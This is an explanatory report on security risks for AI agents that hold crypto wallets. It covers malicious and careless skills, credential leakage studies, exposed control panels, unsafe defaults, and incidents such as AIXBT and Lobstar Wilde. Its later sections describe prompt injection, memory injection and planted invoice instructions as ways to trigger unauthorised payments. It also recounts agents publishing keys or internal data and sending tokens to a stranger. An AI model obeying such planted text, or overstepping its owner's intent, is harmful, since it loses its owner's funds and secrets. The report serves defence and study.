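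Researchers' definitions affect how they describe attacks as well as how many they count. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91 percent of their confirmed malicious skills, while Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, found almost none among 703 malicious skills from public sources. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which can include a false prerequisite. Guo and colleagues mostly classify false prerequisites separately, as impersonation of a trusted program, so the two groups could record different attacks for the same ClawHavoc skill.

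A single busy publisher can also change the result dramatically. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24 percent. That is close to the results of later, much larger surveys:

- *MalSkills* (2026) searched about 150,000 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27 percent.
- The security company ESET flagged more than 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills as malicious, about one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

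Other collections also come mostly from a few accounts. One attacker made 54 percent of the 157 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and two accounts published 81 percent of those Guo and colleagues collected. ClawHub's very high shares in early February therefore reflect how fast a few accounts could upload copies to a small registry, and are poor evidence of how many publishers were dishonest.

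Deleted skills can also distort estimates of how much of ClawHub was malicious. Antiy's count of 1,184 includes every malicious skill it found in ClawHub's history. Most of those had already been deleted when the registry stood at 3,498 skills after the main clean-up, so dividing the first number by the second gives a misleading share of about a third. Percentages are also sometimes repeated without their original context. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, repeats a claim that ClawHavoc's 800 or so skills made up roughly 20 percent of the registry, but Koi's own figures from 16 February put the share below 8 percent.

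Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported a low count because they did not have time to review every skill their software flagged. The gap between *ClawdPwned* and Koi is harder to explain, because both examined ClawHub when it was about the same size. Timing could account for much of it, because a copy of the registry made shortly before the bulk upload, or after the clean-up, would contain few ClawHavoc skills. Their different standards for calling a skill malicious may also have contributed.

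Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* (2026) reports that ESET's collection grew from 60,000 skills to nearly 900,000 between March and May, while its count of malicious ones rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. The malicious share fell from 1 percent to about a third of 1 percent, but owners are not necessarily safer, because there were five times as many malicious skills to avoid. Some of the increase may come from ESET scanning more of the skills that already existed.

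The risk also depends on the kind of tool a person is looking for, which a registry-wide average doesn't show. In the first days of February, someone searching ClawHub for a wallet tracker could have found two dozen fakes, while someone looking for a recipe organiser would have been much safer.

### Downloads, victims and losses

OpenSourceMalware recorded almost 7,000 downloads for hightower6eu's skills. A malicious skill named "clawhub" had 7,743 downloads before its removal, according to Snyk (2026), and the 60 skills that Antiy found still online had 14,285 in total. Download counts don't show how many people the attackers robbed.

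Download counts are easy to inflate. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who later became an adviser to OpenClaw, tested this by publishing a skill with a back door and artificially raising its download count. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the skill's apparent popularity led many real users to download it. Counts also include downloads by researchers and automated scanners, and may include several by the same person.

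The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign on another registry, skills.sh, in which attackers added credential-stealing instructions to previously harmless skills. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs, which found the campaign, stressed that this was the number of downloads, not victims.

For a ClawHavoc download to cost Maria money, she or her agent had to follow the false prerequisite, and the malware had to run without her security software stopping it. The malware then had to find a wallet key, or enough information to unlock one, and the thieves had to use the key before she moved her money. She would be a victim once the infostealer had taken her passwords, even if she never lost any cryptocurrency.

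In February 2026 the blockchain security company SlowMist reviewed the skill registry ClawHub. SlowMist's monitoring tool warned clients about 472 malicious skills, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem*. According to reporting on the review, nobody had clearly documented a theft through ClawHub at the time.

That still seems true in early December. Koi and OpenSourceMalware described in detail what the malware could take, but neither named a victim or gave an amount stolen. Unit 42 came closest with letssendit, describing agents that sent SOL to the operator's wallet, but it did not report how much they sent or whether any owner objected.

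In the campaign that ThreatRoundup describes, the attackers used a stolen GitHub login token to put their malware into 20 genuine developers' repositories. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that a skill stole the token or that anyone lost cryptocurrency.

Whale Alert's *Web3 co-founder nearly loses crypto assets after fake Claude AI link* (2026) reports that in August the crypto developer Numa Lunah was looking for Claude and clicked on a fake download page, which led to an infostealer infection. The malware survived a reinstallation by hiding changes in a skill configuration file, and it nearly gave the attackers control of Lunah's assets. Like Needle Stealer, it arrived through a fake download rather than through a skill registry.

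The lack of documented losses may mean that few people followed the false prerequisites, or that few who did had a well-funded wallet on that computer. Or people may have lost money without knowing that a skill was responsible. An infostealer takes many credentials at once, and a thief can wait weeks before using them. By then, the victim may have forgotten a wallet tracker they tried once. Erasing an infected computer to remove the malware may also destroy the only evidence of how it got there.

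## Keys leaked by careless skills and agents

A skill can leak an owner's private key even if its author meant no harm. For example, the script that pays Maria's supplier might print her key on the screen because its author once needed to check that the key had loaded. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* defines credential leakage as the exposure of a secret to a recipient or channel that the skill's stated function neither declares nor needs. By this definition, a trading skill may send an exchange's API key to that exchange, because it needs the key to trade. Printing the key is a leak, because trading doesn't require anyone to read it.

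The definition of a leak covers both carelessness and deliberate theft, whether or not anyone misuses the secret. A count of leaks therefore includes exposed secrets that nobody has misused, and is usually much higher than the number of thefts of funds.

### How a printed key spreads

Programmers often debug a script by adding temporary lines that print its values. On the programmer's own computer, a line that prints a key shows it to someone who already has it, and the output usually disappears when they close the terminal window.

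In an agent, the same line exposes the key to the model. Suppose Maria keeps her key in a settings file. The payment script reads the file, sends the $40, and prints the key along with a confirmation. The agent's software adds everything the script prints to the context window, as it does with any tool's results. If the model runs on another company's servers, the key has now left Maria's computer. The software also saves the session, including the key, in a transcript on her disk.

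Some skills spread secrets through their written instructions alone. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) describes moltyverse-email, a ClawHub skill that gives an agent its own email address. The skill tells the agent to save the service's API key to memory and to send the owner a link that contains the key. Another skill, prompt-log, exports session transcripts without removing secrets. A user who ran both skills and sent an exported transcript to a colleague would be sending the key too.

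Backups can also expose a key. According to GitGuardian's *Moltbot personal assistant goes viral and so do your secrets*, OpenClaw's workspace, which includes the agent's memory, is designed as a repository for git, a program that tracks changes to files. The documentation encouraged owners to back it up to a private GitHub repository. If Maria later made that repository public, anyone could read a key that the agent had saved there. Deleting the key from the current files wouldn't remove it from the repository, because git keeps earlier versions.

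An attacker without access to Maria's files can also use prompt injection to make the agent repeat a key already in its context or logs.

Debugging logs exposed wallets to theft before agents existed. In 2022 thieves took about $4 million in cryptocurrency, and ITPro's *Auditors blame massive $4 million cryptocurrency heist on leaky logging technology* reports that two auditing firms traced the theft to the Slope wallet. Slope's app logged user activity through an outside service called Sentry. Its developers had not configured Sentry to remove sensitive information, so the logs included recovery phrases, and anyone with access to them could take the users' money. An agent's software records what scripts print as part of its normal work, so a similar leak could happen without an added logging service.

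*How Your Credentials Are Leaked* recommends that agent software remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the output reaches the model. This should work fairly well for API keys, many of which begin with a distinctive prefix. Ethereum private keys are harder to recognise because transaction identifiers are also 64 hexadecimal characters long, and the agent may need those to confirm a payment. The software could instead check the output for known secrets, but it would miss a key that the script had just created. The simplest remedy is for the skill's author to delete the line that prints the secret.

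### A study of 17,022 skills

To find out how often skills leak credentials, researchers took a snapshot of the SkillsMP registry on 12 February 2026, which contained 170,226 skills, including old ones. Testing them all would have taken too long, so they tested a stratified random sample of 17,022 (one in ten), drawn separately from different groups of skills.

They first searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of nine types of credential, including API keys, passwords and crypto wallet keys. They set aside the 8,343 skills, nearly half the sample, that had none, and searched the rest for signs of mishandling. In the instructions, this could be a word such as "token" close to a verb such as "send" or "log", or a phrase typical of prompt injection. In the code, it was a credential passed to a function that prints text, writes a file or contacts another computer. This left 3,156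 skills.

The researchers then ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated container. They put fake credentials where skills normally look for them and gave each credential a unique marker so they could trace it. They ran each skill three times under benign conditions, giving the agent an ordinary task of the kind the skill advertised. In three more runs, under adversarial conditions, the skill also read outside content, such as a web page, that contained a planted instruction to reveal the credential. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two benign runs or at least one adversarial run.

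Finally, three of the researchers independently compared what each skill claimed to do with what it had done. They cleared 907 skills that had sent credentials only where their declared function required it. An automated test alone would have counted these as leaks. Of the remaining 520, they judged 437 to be careless and 83 to be malicious, with the malicious ones much like the skills in the ClawHavoc campaign.

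The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues between them. The study's percentages are easy to misread because they have several different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Count and denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that leaked credentials | 3.1% | 520 of the 17,022 skills sampled |
| Leaking skills that were careless, not malicious | 84.0% | 437 of the 520 leaking skills |
| Issues caused by debug and other exposed output | 73.5% | 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in careless skills |
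| Careless skills with that kind of issue | 80.5% | 352 of the 437 careless skills |
| Issues caused by secrets written into the skill's files | 18.2% | 249 of the 1,371 issues in careless skills |
| Leaks that depended on both instructions and code | 76.3% | 397 of the 520 leaking skills |

Debug output accounted for 59 percent of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills, and was the most common problem whether measured by share of issues or share of skills. The share of skills is more useful to an owner, because a script that prints a key in ten places is hardly more dangerous than one that prints it once.

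The 76.3 percent matters to anyone who reviews a skill before installing it. Instructions that tell the agent to pass the owner's key to a script can look reasonable on their own, and so can a script that prints its inputs. A reviewer has to read them together to see that the script will print the key.

The study also reports that 466 of the 520 skills, or 89.6 percent, leaked credentials during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with its own test results. Only 283 skills, or 54 percent, leaked in at least two of the three benign runs. The other 237 leaked in an adversarial run but in no more than one benign run. The 89.6 percent figure makes more sense as the share that leaked while running, with or without an attack.

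The researchers probably missed some leaks, because each run could last only two minutes and their code analysis could lose track of a secret once a script had copied it into another variable. But most of the leaks they found were less serious than they might sound. In 394 of the 520 skills, the secret appeared in printed output that the agent's software passes to the model. This puts the secret at risk, but an attacker would still have to extract it from there.

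### Secrets left in files and copies

In 107 of the careless skills, the author wrote a working secret directly into the published files, a practice called hard-coding. The secret usually belongs to the author, who is therefore the most likely victim. One web-scraping skill included the login cookies from someone's account, and everyone who ran the skill sent those cookies with each request.

About 72 percent of the hard-coded cases came from projects whose change records mentioned an AI coding assistant. Many developers of agent skills presumably use one, so this figure doesn't show that the assistants caused the leaks. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* cites a better comparison from a GitGuardian report, which found that AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate on public GitHub in 2025.

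After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6 percent of the hard-coded cases. But the same secrets survived in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a project that other people keep under their own accounts. An author who deletes a password from the original can't delete it from the forks. If the author has also cancelled the password, the copies are harmless.

Careless storage was a smaller problem. Seventy-seven skills passed secrets through places that other programs on the computer may be able to read, such as a program's start-up command. Five more left secrets in temporary files, caches or similar remnants. One, a tool for packaging Mac applications, wrote a developer's signing key to a folder that any program on the machine could open.

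### How far the results apply to wallets

Crypto wallet keys were one of the nine types of credential in the search, but the study doesn't include a count of how many of the 520 skills leaked one. The fake credentials it describes resembled keys for services such as OpenAI and Amazon's cloud.

Agent software captures printed text whatever it contains, so a line of code that prints a private key would expose it just as one that prints an API key does. The overall rate of 3.1 percent is a poor guide to wallet skills, however, because half the sample had nothing to do with credentials. Careless leaks affected 2.6 percent of all the skills but 5 percent of the 8,679 that showed any sign of handling a credential. Skills that handle private keys belong in the second group, so 5 percent is a better starting point. The true figure for wallet skills could be lower if their developers take more care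 with money, or higher if many of them are beginners.

Snyk's automated scan of all 3,984 skills on ClawHub found a similar figure, with 283, or 7.1 percent, mishandling secrets. One example is a shopping skill that tells the agent to collect the owner's card number and, with permission, save it to memory for next time. The two surveys covered different registries and used different methods, so the gap between their figures doesn't mean that skill authors on ClawHub were more careless.

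Hard-coding keys probably matters less for wallets than for other services. An author who publishes the key to a funded wallet is likely to find out quickly, because somebody will empty it, whereas a published API key may go unnoticed for months.

### Wallet skills that write secrets to disk

ClawHub's audits include examples of skills that handle wallet secrets carelessly. One such skill, *Agentic Wallet*, helps agents create wallets with several providers. An NVIDIA scanner found that the skill's examples had users save wallet passwords and a provider's API key in plaintext files. The examples didn't warn that these secrets could also end up in backups or command history. The audit otherwise describes the skill as coherent, and nothing in it suggests that the author meant to steal.

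According to the copy of the instructions in Implexa's *Agentic Wallet*, the skill encrypts wallets stored on the owner's computer, and the examples restrict the password file so that only the owner's user account can read it. These precautions keep out other people who use the same computer, but not Maria's other skills if they run without a sandbox. One of those skills could obtain the private key by copying both the encrypted wallet and the password file.

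An author might do this because an agent that pays bills overnight needs access to the password when nobody is there to type it. The audit recommends a secret manager, a program that stores secrets in encrypted form and releases them on request. This keeps the password out of ordinary files and backups, but the agent's own process can still obtain it. A separate signer avoids this problem. Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet* describes one setup where the agent logs in with a code sent by email and no private key enters its context.

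ClawHub's *ClawSwarm Agent Wallet* is a simpler skill with a worse mistake. The example on its page creates a private key, prints it and saves it unencrypted, with only a reminder to "Save securely!" An agent that followed the example would have the key in its context as soon as it created the wallet. All 64 antivirus products that checked the skill called it clean. It contained no malware, but a clean result doesn't show whether a skill handles its owner's key safely.

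Deleting a saved recovery phrase may not be enough to protect it. ClawHub's *ClawCast Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes a skill that saves the phrase in a text file and tries to delete the file an hour later. Backup software or another skill could copy the file during that hour. The deletion also depends on a scheduling program that the skill tries to install with administrator rights, so the phrase may stay on the disk if the installation fails. Either way, the skill keeps the wallet's password in a separate plaintext file so that the agent can work unattended.

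The audits document risky instructions, and none of them reports a theft.

### When an agent publishes a key

Most of the leaks above have no known victim. In February 2026, however, an AI agent called Owockibot published the private key to its own wallet, which cost about $2,100. If a separate signer had held the key, the agent could not have published it.

An agent can publish confidential information without an attacker asking for it. *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, describes a case on ClawdINT, a site he runs where AI agents post assessments of current events. An OpenClaw agent using the site apparently also had access to a security company's internal intelligence platform. It found relevant material there and published a well-written assessment on ClawdINT, correctly naming the source. The agent had treated the internal material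 like any other information.

No key leaked in that case, but an agent with a private key in its context and permission to post in public could leak the key by making the same mistake, for instance when someone asks how it makes payments. The owner may see nothing wrong with giving the agent either a wallet or a way to post. Maria might give her agent a social media account months after she gave it a wallet, forgetting that the key is in its memory.

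Thieves can use a published key within minutes. CoinTurk reports that in June 2024 Brian Guan, co-founder of the crypto application Unlonely, made a GitHub repository public after forgetting it contained his private keys. He lost $40,000 and said someone withdrew the funds within two minutes. No agent was involved, but the speed suggests thieves use software to search new public code for keys. Maria might be too late even if she deleted a post containing her key as soon as she saw it.

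### What to do after a leak

If an API key leaks, the company that issued it can revoke it and issue a new one without changing the account. Every copy of the old key then stops working, including those in transcripts and forks.

*Incident Report* (Durbin, 2024) describes a leak at PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software. Ee Durbin, one of PyPI's administrators, accidentally included a GitHub access token in software published in March 2023. The token gave administrator access to the code repositories of PyPI and the Python language. Someone reported the leak in June 2024, more than a year later. Durbin revoked the token immediately, and a review of the account's activity found no sign of misuse.

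A leaked key can keep working until someone revokes it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that an xAI employee published an API key on GitHub that gave access to the company's private language models, and the key still worked two months later.

Nobody can revoke a wallet's private key, and the owner of an ordinary account can't change the key without changing the address, because the address depends on the key. A reader commenting on Schneier's *South Korean Police Accidentally Post Cryptocurrency Wallet Password* notes that restoring the same recovery phrase on a new device doesn't help, because it regenerates the same keys. After a leak, the owner has to create a new wallet with a new phrase and move everything to it before a thief takes it.

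If Maria found her key in a transcript, she should first stop the agent, which takes seconds, and then move the money to a new wallet created on a different device, in case the first is infected. If the recovery phrase had also leaked, she would have to empty every other account generated from it. Moving stablecoins normally requires a little ether for the network fee. If a thief had already taken her ether, she would have to send more to the compromised account, and the thief could take that too.

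Maria should move the money if she suspects that someone has copied the key, without waiting for proof. GitHub's records helped Durbin check for misuse, but a thief can keep a copy of a private key for months without leaving a trace on the blockchain. Moving the money involves only a small fee and some inconvenience.

Before Maria gives the agent the new key, she has to find out how the old one leaked. Otherwise, the payment script will print the new key at the next invoice. The old address will also remain unsafe. If a customer has saved it and pays Maria there a year later, whoever has the old key can take that payment.

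## Unsafe defaults and exposed installations

Maria could install only honest, carefully written skills and still lose her money because of a misconfiguration. This is a setting that grants more access than the task needs, even though the software works as designed. For example, if she puts her agent's control panel on the internet to use while travelling and doesn't set a password, a stranger who finds the page can give the agent orders.

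Updating the software or correcting a skill won't necessarily fix a misconfiguration, such as a panel that Maria opened herself. Developers have to issue updates for software flaws, which make a program do something they didn't intend, and a skill's author has to correct careless instructions or code that expose a secret. Many misconfigurations, though, are defaults, which the supplier chose and which apply if the owner changes nothing.

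### Control panels on the public internet

OpenClaw users can manage their agent through a web page, where they change settings, read old conversations and store API keys. The page connects to the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that receives messages and passes them to the agent. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that the gateway normally accepts connections only from the same computer, and that OpenClaw recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many users put the page directly on the internet instead.

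Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, found 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard, another security company, counted 40,214 in February. SecurityScorecard later raised its figure to 135,000. CyberDesserts (2026) searched Censys's data on 31 March and found 63,070, as reported in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

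The scans show that tens of thousands of panels were reachable, but not whether the number was rising or falling by spring. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure had fallen by about 53 percent since February, but it compares scans from two different companies. Censys's own count nearly tripled between January and March. That comparison is also unreliable, because Censys's January search covered only pages titled with the agent's two older names and would have missed any already titled OpenClaw.

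Most of the reachable panels Censys found still required a token, which works like a password. The University of Hong Kong's alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* put the number of panels with no login at more than 900.

Estimates of the share of exposed installations with a serious software flaw vary too. Infosecurity Magazine reports 63 percent, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent. SecurityScorecard's count of 12,812 vulnerable installations would be 32 percent of the 40,214. None of these figures measures how many of the agents had a wallet.

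Anyone who gets into the control panel of a wallet-connected agent can copy a private key from its settings or old conversations. If a separate signer holds the key, the intruder can tell the agent to transfer funds instead. TechRadar's *AI agents like OpenClaw could do more harm than good* warns that such a transfer might not raise an alarm because it looks like the agent's normal work.

### Visitors who looked like the owner

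Some owners of open panels thought their panels required a login. In early versions, the gateway accepted any connection from its own computer without one. Owners who wanted remote access often added a reverse proxy, a program that forwards requests from the internet to the gateway. The proxy usually ran on the same computer, so the gateway treated every visitor as local.

Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher who later published the test skill with a back door, found panels in this state. Mynavi News reports that he obtained an Anthropic API key, a Telegram bot token, Slack credentials and past conversations. He thought the automatic trust was reasonable on a developer's own machine, but unsafe behind a proxy unless the owner set a password or listed the proxy in the settings.

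This counts as a misconfiguration because the gateway followed its rules and a setting could have prevented the problem. The mistake was easy to make, but OpenClaw has since made it much harder. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway now requires a login even for local connections and rejects requests from any proxy the owner hasn't listed. It won't start without a login if other machines can reach it, and it refuses passwords copied from published examples.

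SecurityScorecard also blamed the default network setting. Techzine repeats its claim that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces by default, and so accepts connections from outside the computer. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) checked the claim against OpenClaw's code from early February. An ordinary installation accepted connections only from its own computer, but the configuration for containers, which are isolated packages that many people use on rented servers, accepted them more widely. According to the same analysis, 78 percent of the exposed installations still showed one of the agent's older names, so many may have been running older versions with more permissive defaults.

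### CVE-2026-25253

Even owners with strict settings were vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that OpenClaw fixed at the end of January. (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed software flaws.) The control panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without asking, and sent it the owner's stored token. To steal the token, an attacker only had to get the owner to click a link or visit a malicious page that supplied the attacker's address.

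With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway, switch off the sandbox, loosen the rules on tools and run commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) adds that the attack worked even when the gateway accepted only local connections, because the victim's own browser started the connection.

The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). OpenClaw released the fix, version 2026.1.29, on 30 January, two days before the public record of the flaw appeared. In an assessment dated 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that demonstration code existed and that a successful attack gave total control, but it did not consider the attack automatable (GCVE vulnerability database, 2026).

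Updating OpenClaw fixed the vulnerability, but a stolen token could still work afterward. If Maria had clicked such a link before updating, she would also have needed to replace the token and check whether anyone had changed her settings.

### Moltbook and AIXBT

An owner can also depend on settings that someone else controls. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened on 27 January 2026. Within days the cloud security company Wiz found a key to the site's database in the code that every visitor's browser downloads.

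Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Supabase, the company hosting the database, designs such keys to be public. The key only identifies the project, and separate rules, called row-level security, determine which records a visitor can read or change. Moltbook hadn't set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read or change every record.

SecurityBrief Asia reports that the database held about 1.5 million API keys, thousands of private conversations between agents and about 30,000 email addresses; teiss' *Moltbook data leak exposes API tokens, private messages and weak authentication controls* reports around 35,000 email addresses. Some of the private messages contained keys for other services, including OpenAI's. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem to the site's creator, Matt Schlicht, who had said he "didn't write one line of code" for it.

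An agent that had sent its wallet key in a private message would have exposed the key as well. Visitors could also change the database, so even an agent whose key was safe could have been at risk. An intruder could have rewritten posts that other agents were about to read, adding instructions to send money.

An intruder can steal an agent's funds through its control panel alone, as happened to AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on social media. At 2:00 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025, someone got into its dashboard and queued two instructions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. In response, the agent sent the attacker 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,200.

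The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the money came from a "simulation wallet", which AIXBT used to build model portfolios. Its maintainer, 0rxbt, then paused the dashboard and moved the keys. Nothing suggests the attacker copied a key, so the attack looks like unauthorised signing.

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got into the dashboard. A missing login would make the theft a case of misconfiguration, but a stolen password or a software flaw would fit the known facts equally well. However the attacker got in, a limit on transfers could have saved most of the money, and preparing model portfolios doesn't require permission to send 55 ether to an unknown recipient.

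### Commands that run without asking

Automatic approval gives more power to people who can already influence the agent, though it doesn't give anyone new access. If someone plants an instruction in an invoice, Maria might catch the resulting command when the agent asks for permission. Automatic approval removes that check, leaving only the model to reject the instruction.

OpenClaw has become stricter about logins but looser about approvals. Its code from early February required confirmation before running commands, according to the *STRIKE Report Analysis*. By April, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described running without approval as "now the default host behavior". The company calls this YOLO ("you only live once") mode.

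| OpenClaw default | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network access, ordinary installation | Same computer only | Same computer only |
| Network access, container | Other machines too | Other machines too, with a compulsory login |
| Login for local connections | None | Token or password |
| Visitors through an unlisted proxy | Same trust as the owner | No access |
| Commands on the owner's computer | Confirmation first | No confirmation |

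By May, OpenClaw was testing a middle course, the "auto" mode introduced in its *Safer Than YOLO*. Commands on the owner's approved list run immediately. A second model reviews any others and can allow a low-risk command once, while anything doubtful goes to the owner. OpenClaw said it might eventually make this mode the default for more users, but at the time owners had to switch it on.

The August release let owners choose a permission level for each session, from read-only to full access. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, existing sessions kept their previous settings. Maria could therefore install the update, read about the new controls, and continue in an old session with her permissions unchanged.

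These approvals apply to commands on the computer. If Maria's agent pays through a separate payment service, she also needs to check whether that service requires her approval before it signs a transaction.

### Wallet skills that start without limits

Some wallet skills allow every payment by default. One lets an agent transfer money, exchange tokens and send arbitrary instructions to smart contracts through an outside service. The service permits all of these actions if nobody has set a policy, according to *Agent Wallet*, an audit page on the skill registry ClawHub.

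The owner is supposed to claim the wallet and then set limits. If Maria deposits $2,000 before doing so, anyone who obtains the wallet's API key or manipulates the agent can send the full amount to any address. The audit advises claiming the wallet immediately and starting with a very small balance. Having the service refuse all payments until she sets a limit would be safer still.

An agent that can make arbitrary contract calls can also grant token allowances. If Maria's agent grants an exchange contract an unlimited allowance to trade $40 of stablecoins, anyone who controls the contract or finds a flaw in it could take the rest of her stablecoins, even if the agent's own transfers are capped. A $40 allowance would be enough for the trade, but the next trade would require another allowance and another network fee.

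ClawHub's *Safe Skills* covers a similar product, which the audit calls "not deceptive". This product also allows transfers and arbitrary transactions, and its instructions don't clearly tell the agent to ask the owner first.

Another skill on the registry has the same name as the first but works differently. According to ClawHub's *Agent Wallet* audit, it reads the owner's recovery phrase, derives the private key and can immediately move stablecoins between blockchains, with no preview or confirmation. The skill also lists "transfer" as an activation word, so a request to transfer files could trigger it. Because the skill combines permissive defaults with careless handling of a secret, Maria would need both a spending limit and a safer place for the recovery phrase.

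The audit lists 15 findings for that skill, but they come from an automated scanner, and several describe the same problem in different scripts. None of the three audits reports a theft. ClawHub's malware scanners cleared all three skills.

### Lobstar Wilde gives away its tokens

An agent with excessive permissions can lose money even if nobody breaks in. Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde and gave it $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL to turn into $1 million. The agent also held a large amount of LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token traded mostly as a joke or a gamble).

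On 22 February 2026, two days after Pash funded the wallet, an X user told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. HodlFM reports that the agent replied with a link to a transfer of 52.4 million LOBSTAR, about 5 percent of the total supply. The tokens were worth $441,788 at the market price. According to ForkLog, the agent then posted that it had "tried to send a beggar four dollars" and had accidentally sent everything.

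OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to the agent misreading a request for a small donation. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that observers suspected a mistake with decimals or the wallet's interface. The blockchain records what the agent sent, but not why. It also shows that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000, so the headline figure may overstate what he could have got for all of them.

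This case still fits the definition of misconfiguration, because an agent that gives away a few dollars doesn't need permission to give away everything it owns. Even if Pash wanted it to trade the whole balance, which required broad access, trading tokens on an exchange doesn't require the right to send them to a stranger for nothing. A wallet can treat the two differently. If the observers are right about the decimals, a software error probably caused the transfer, and the missing limit determined how much it cost.

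The limit would have had to cover every asset in the wallet, because a 4 SOL cap on donations would have done nothing if it applied only to SOL.

### Who should answer for a default?

OpenClaw puts much of the responsibility on owners. Its security guide calls the no-approval default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", and offers stricter settings to copy and a command that checks an installation for common mistakes. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard told TechRadar that users need to think carefully about the permissions they grant, but added that security had not been a priority in OpenClaw's development.

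This argument has some merit. An owner who reads the advice but still puts the control panel on the internet and turns off the login has chosen to accept the risk. Strict defaults also have drawbacks. If an agent asks permission for every command, many owners will stop reading the requests or turn them off, and owners who run it inside a secure sandbox gain little from the interruptions.

Crypto companies had a similar argument about a trader who lost nearly $50 million in a single token trade. Protos' *Inside DeFi 008* reports that Stani Kulechov, founder of the lending service Aave, listed the warnings the trader had ignored, but accepted that the industry needed "additional guardrails". CoW Swap, a trading service, defended not blocking such trades, arguing that someone may urgently need to sell during a market crash, even at a terrible price.

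That trader at least saw the warnings. If Maria's agent pays bills overnight, a warning may appear only in text that the agent reads, or in a setup guide she skimmed months ago. Moltbook's users had no setting they could change to protect themselves, but a supplier can protect every new user by changing one setting, as OpenClaw did when it made logins compulsory.

The inconvenience of a safer default should matter too. Approving commands interrupts users repeatedly, so reasonable people can disagree about how often an agent should ask. Setting a spending limit before the first payment takes a few minutes, and the loss it prevents may be permanent. Suppliers therefore have a much weaker excuse for a wallet that allows unlimited payments until someone objects than for an agent that runs commands without asking.

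Suppliers also have to describe their defaults accurately. In October 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* page told owners that the product "ships with conservative defaults" and that they would be "in good shape" if they kept them. This is a fair description of network access on an ordinary computer. But an owner who keeps the defaults and adds a wallet has an agent that can run commands outside a sandbox without asking.

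## Theft without a stolen key

Maria could fix all these settings, move her private key to a separate signer, and still lose money if an attacker got her agent to request a payment. The request would go through the same channel as her legitimate payments, so the attacker wouldn't need to break into anything.

### Why the signer approves the payment

Unauthorised signing is a confused-deputy problem, as when a compiler overwrote a billing file. Someone who writes a fake invoice can't request payments from Maria's account, but her agent can. If the agent copies the payment address from the invoice, it uses Maria's permission to send her money where the invoice's author wants.

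The signer approves the payment because the request really did come from Maria's agent, and the blockchain accepts it because the signature is valid.

Signed records don't solve the problem either. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates, which record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested the protocol by planting instructions in product descriptions to change how an agent ranked the products. A signature can prove that nobody changed a mandate after it was signed, but this attack happens before signing, so the mandate is cryptographically valid even though it doesn't match what the user meant.

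### Where an attacker can plant text

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study led from Princeton University, divide everything an agent considers when it chooses an action into four parts:

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

The context *c* at step *t* consists of the user's prompt *p*, data *d* from outside sources such as web pages and price feeds, fixed knowledge *k*, and the history *h* of earlier interactions. The model chooses its next action from all four together, so an attacker who can write to any one of them may be able to influence a payment. The study concentrates on three attacks:

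- In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent as a user, and the malicious text is in the prompt. For example, a stranger might message a public trading agent and talk it into sending tokens.
- In indirect prompt injection, the malicious text is in the outside data. The planted sentence on Maria's supplier's invoice page is an example.
- In memory injection, the malicious text is in the history. Maria's agent might find a false record that she approved a new payment address last month.

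Whether an attack is direct or indirect depends on whose orders the agent is supposed to take. If an agent works for only one person, a stranger's social media post is outside data. Bankr accepts payment commands in public posts, so it could treat the same post as a user's prompt.

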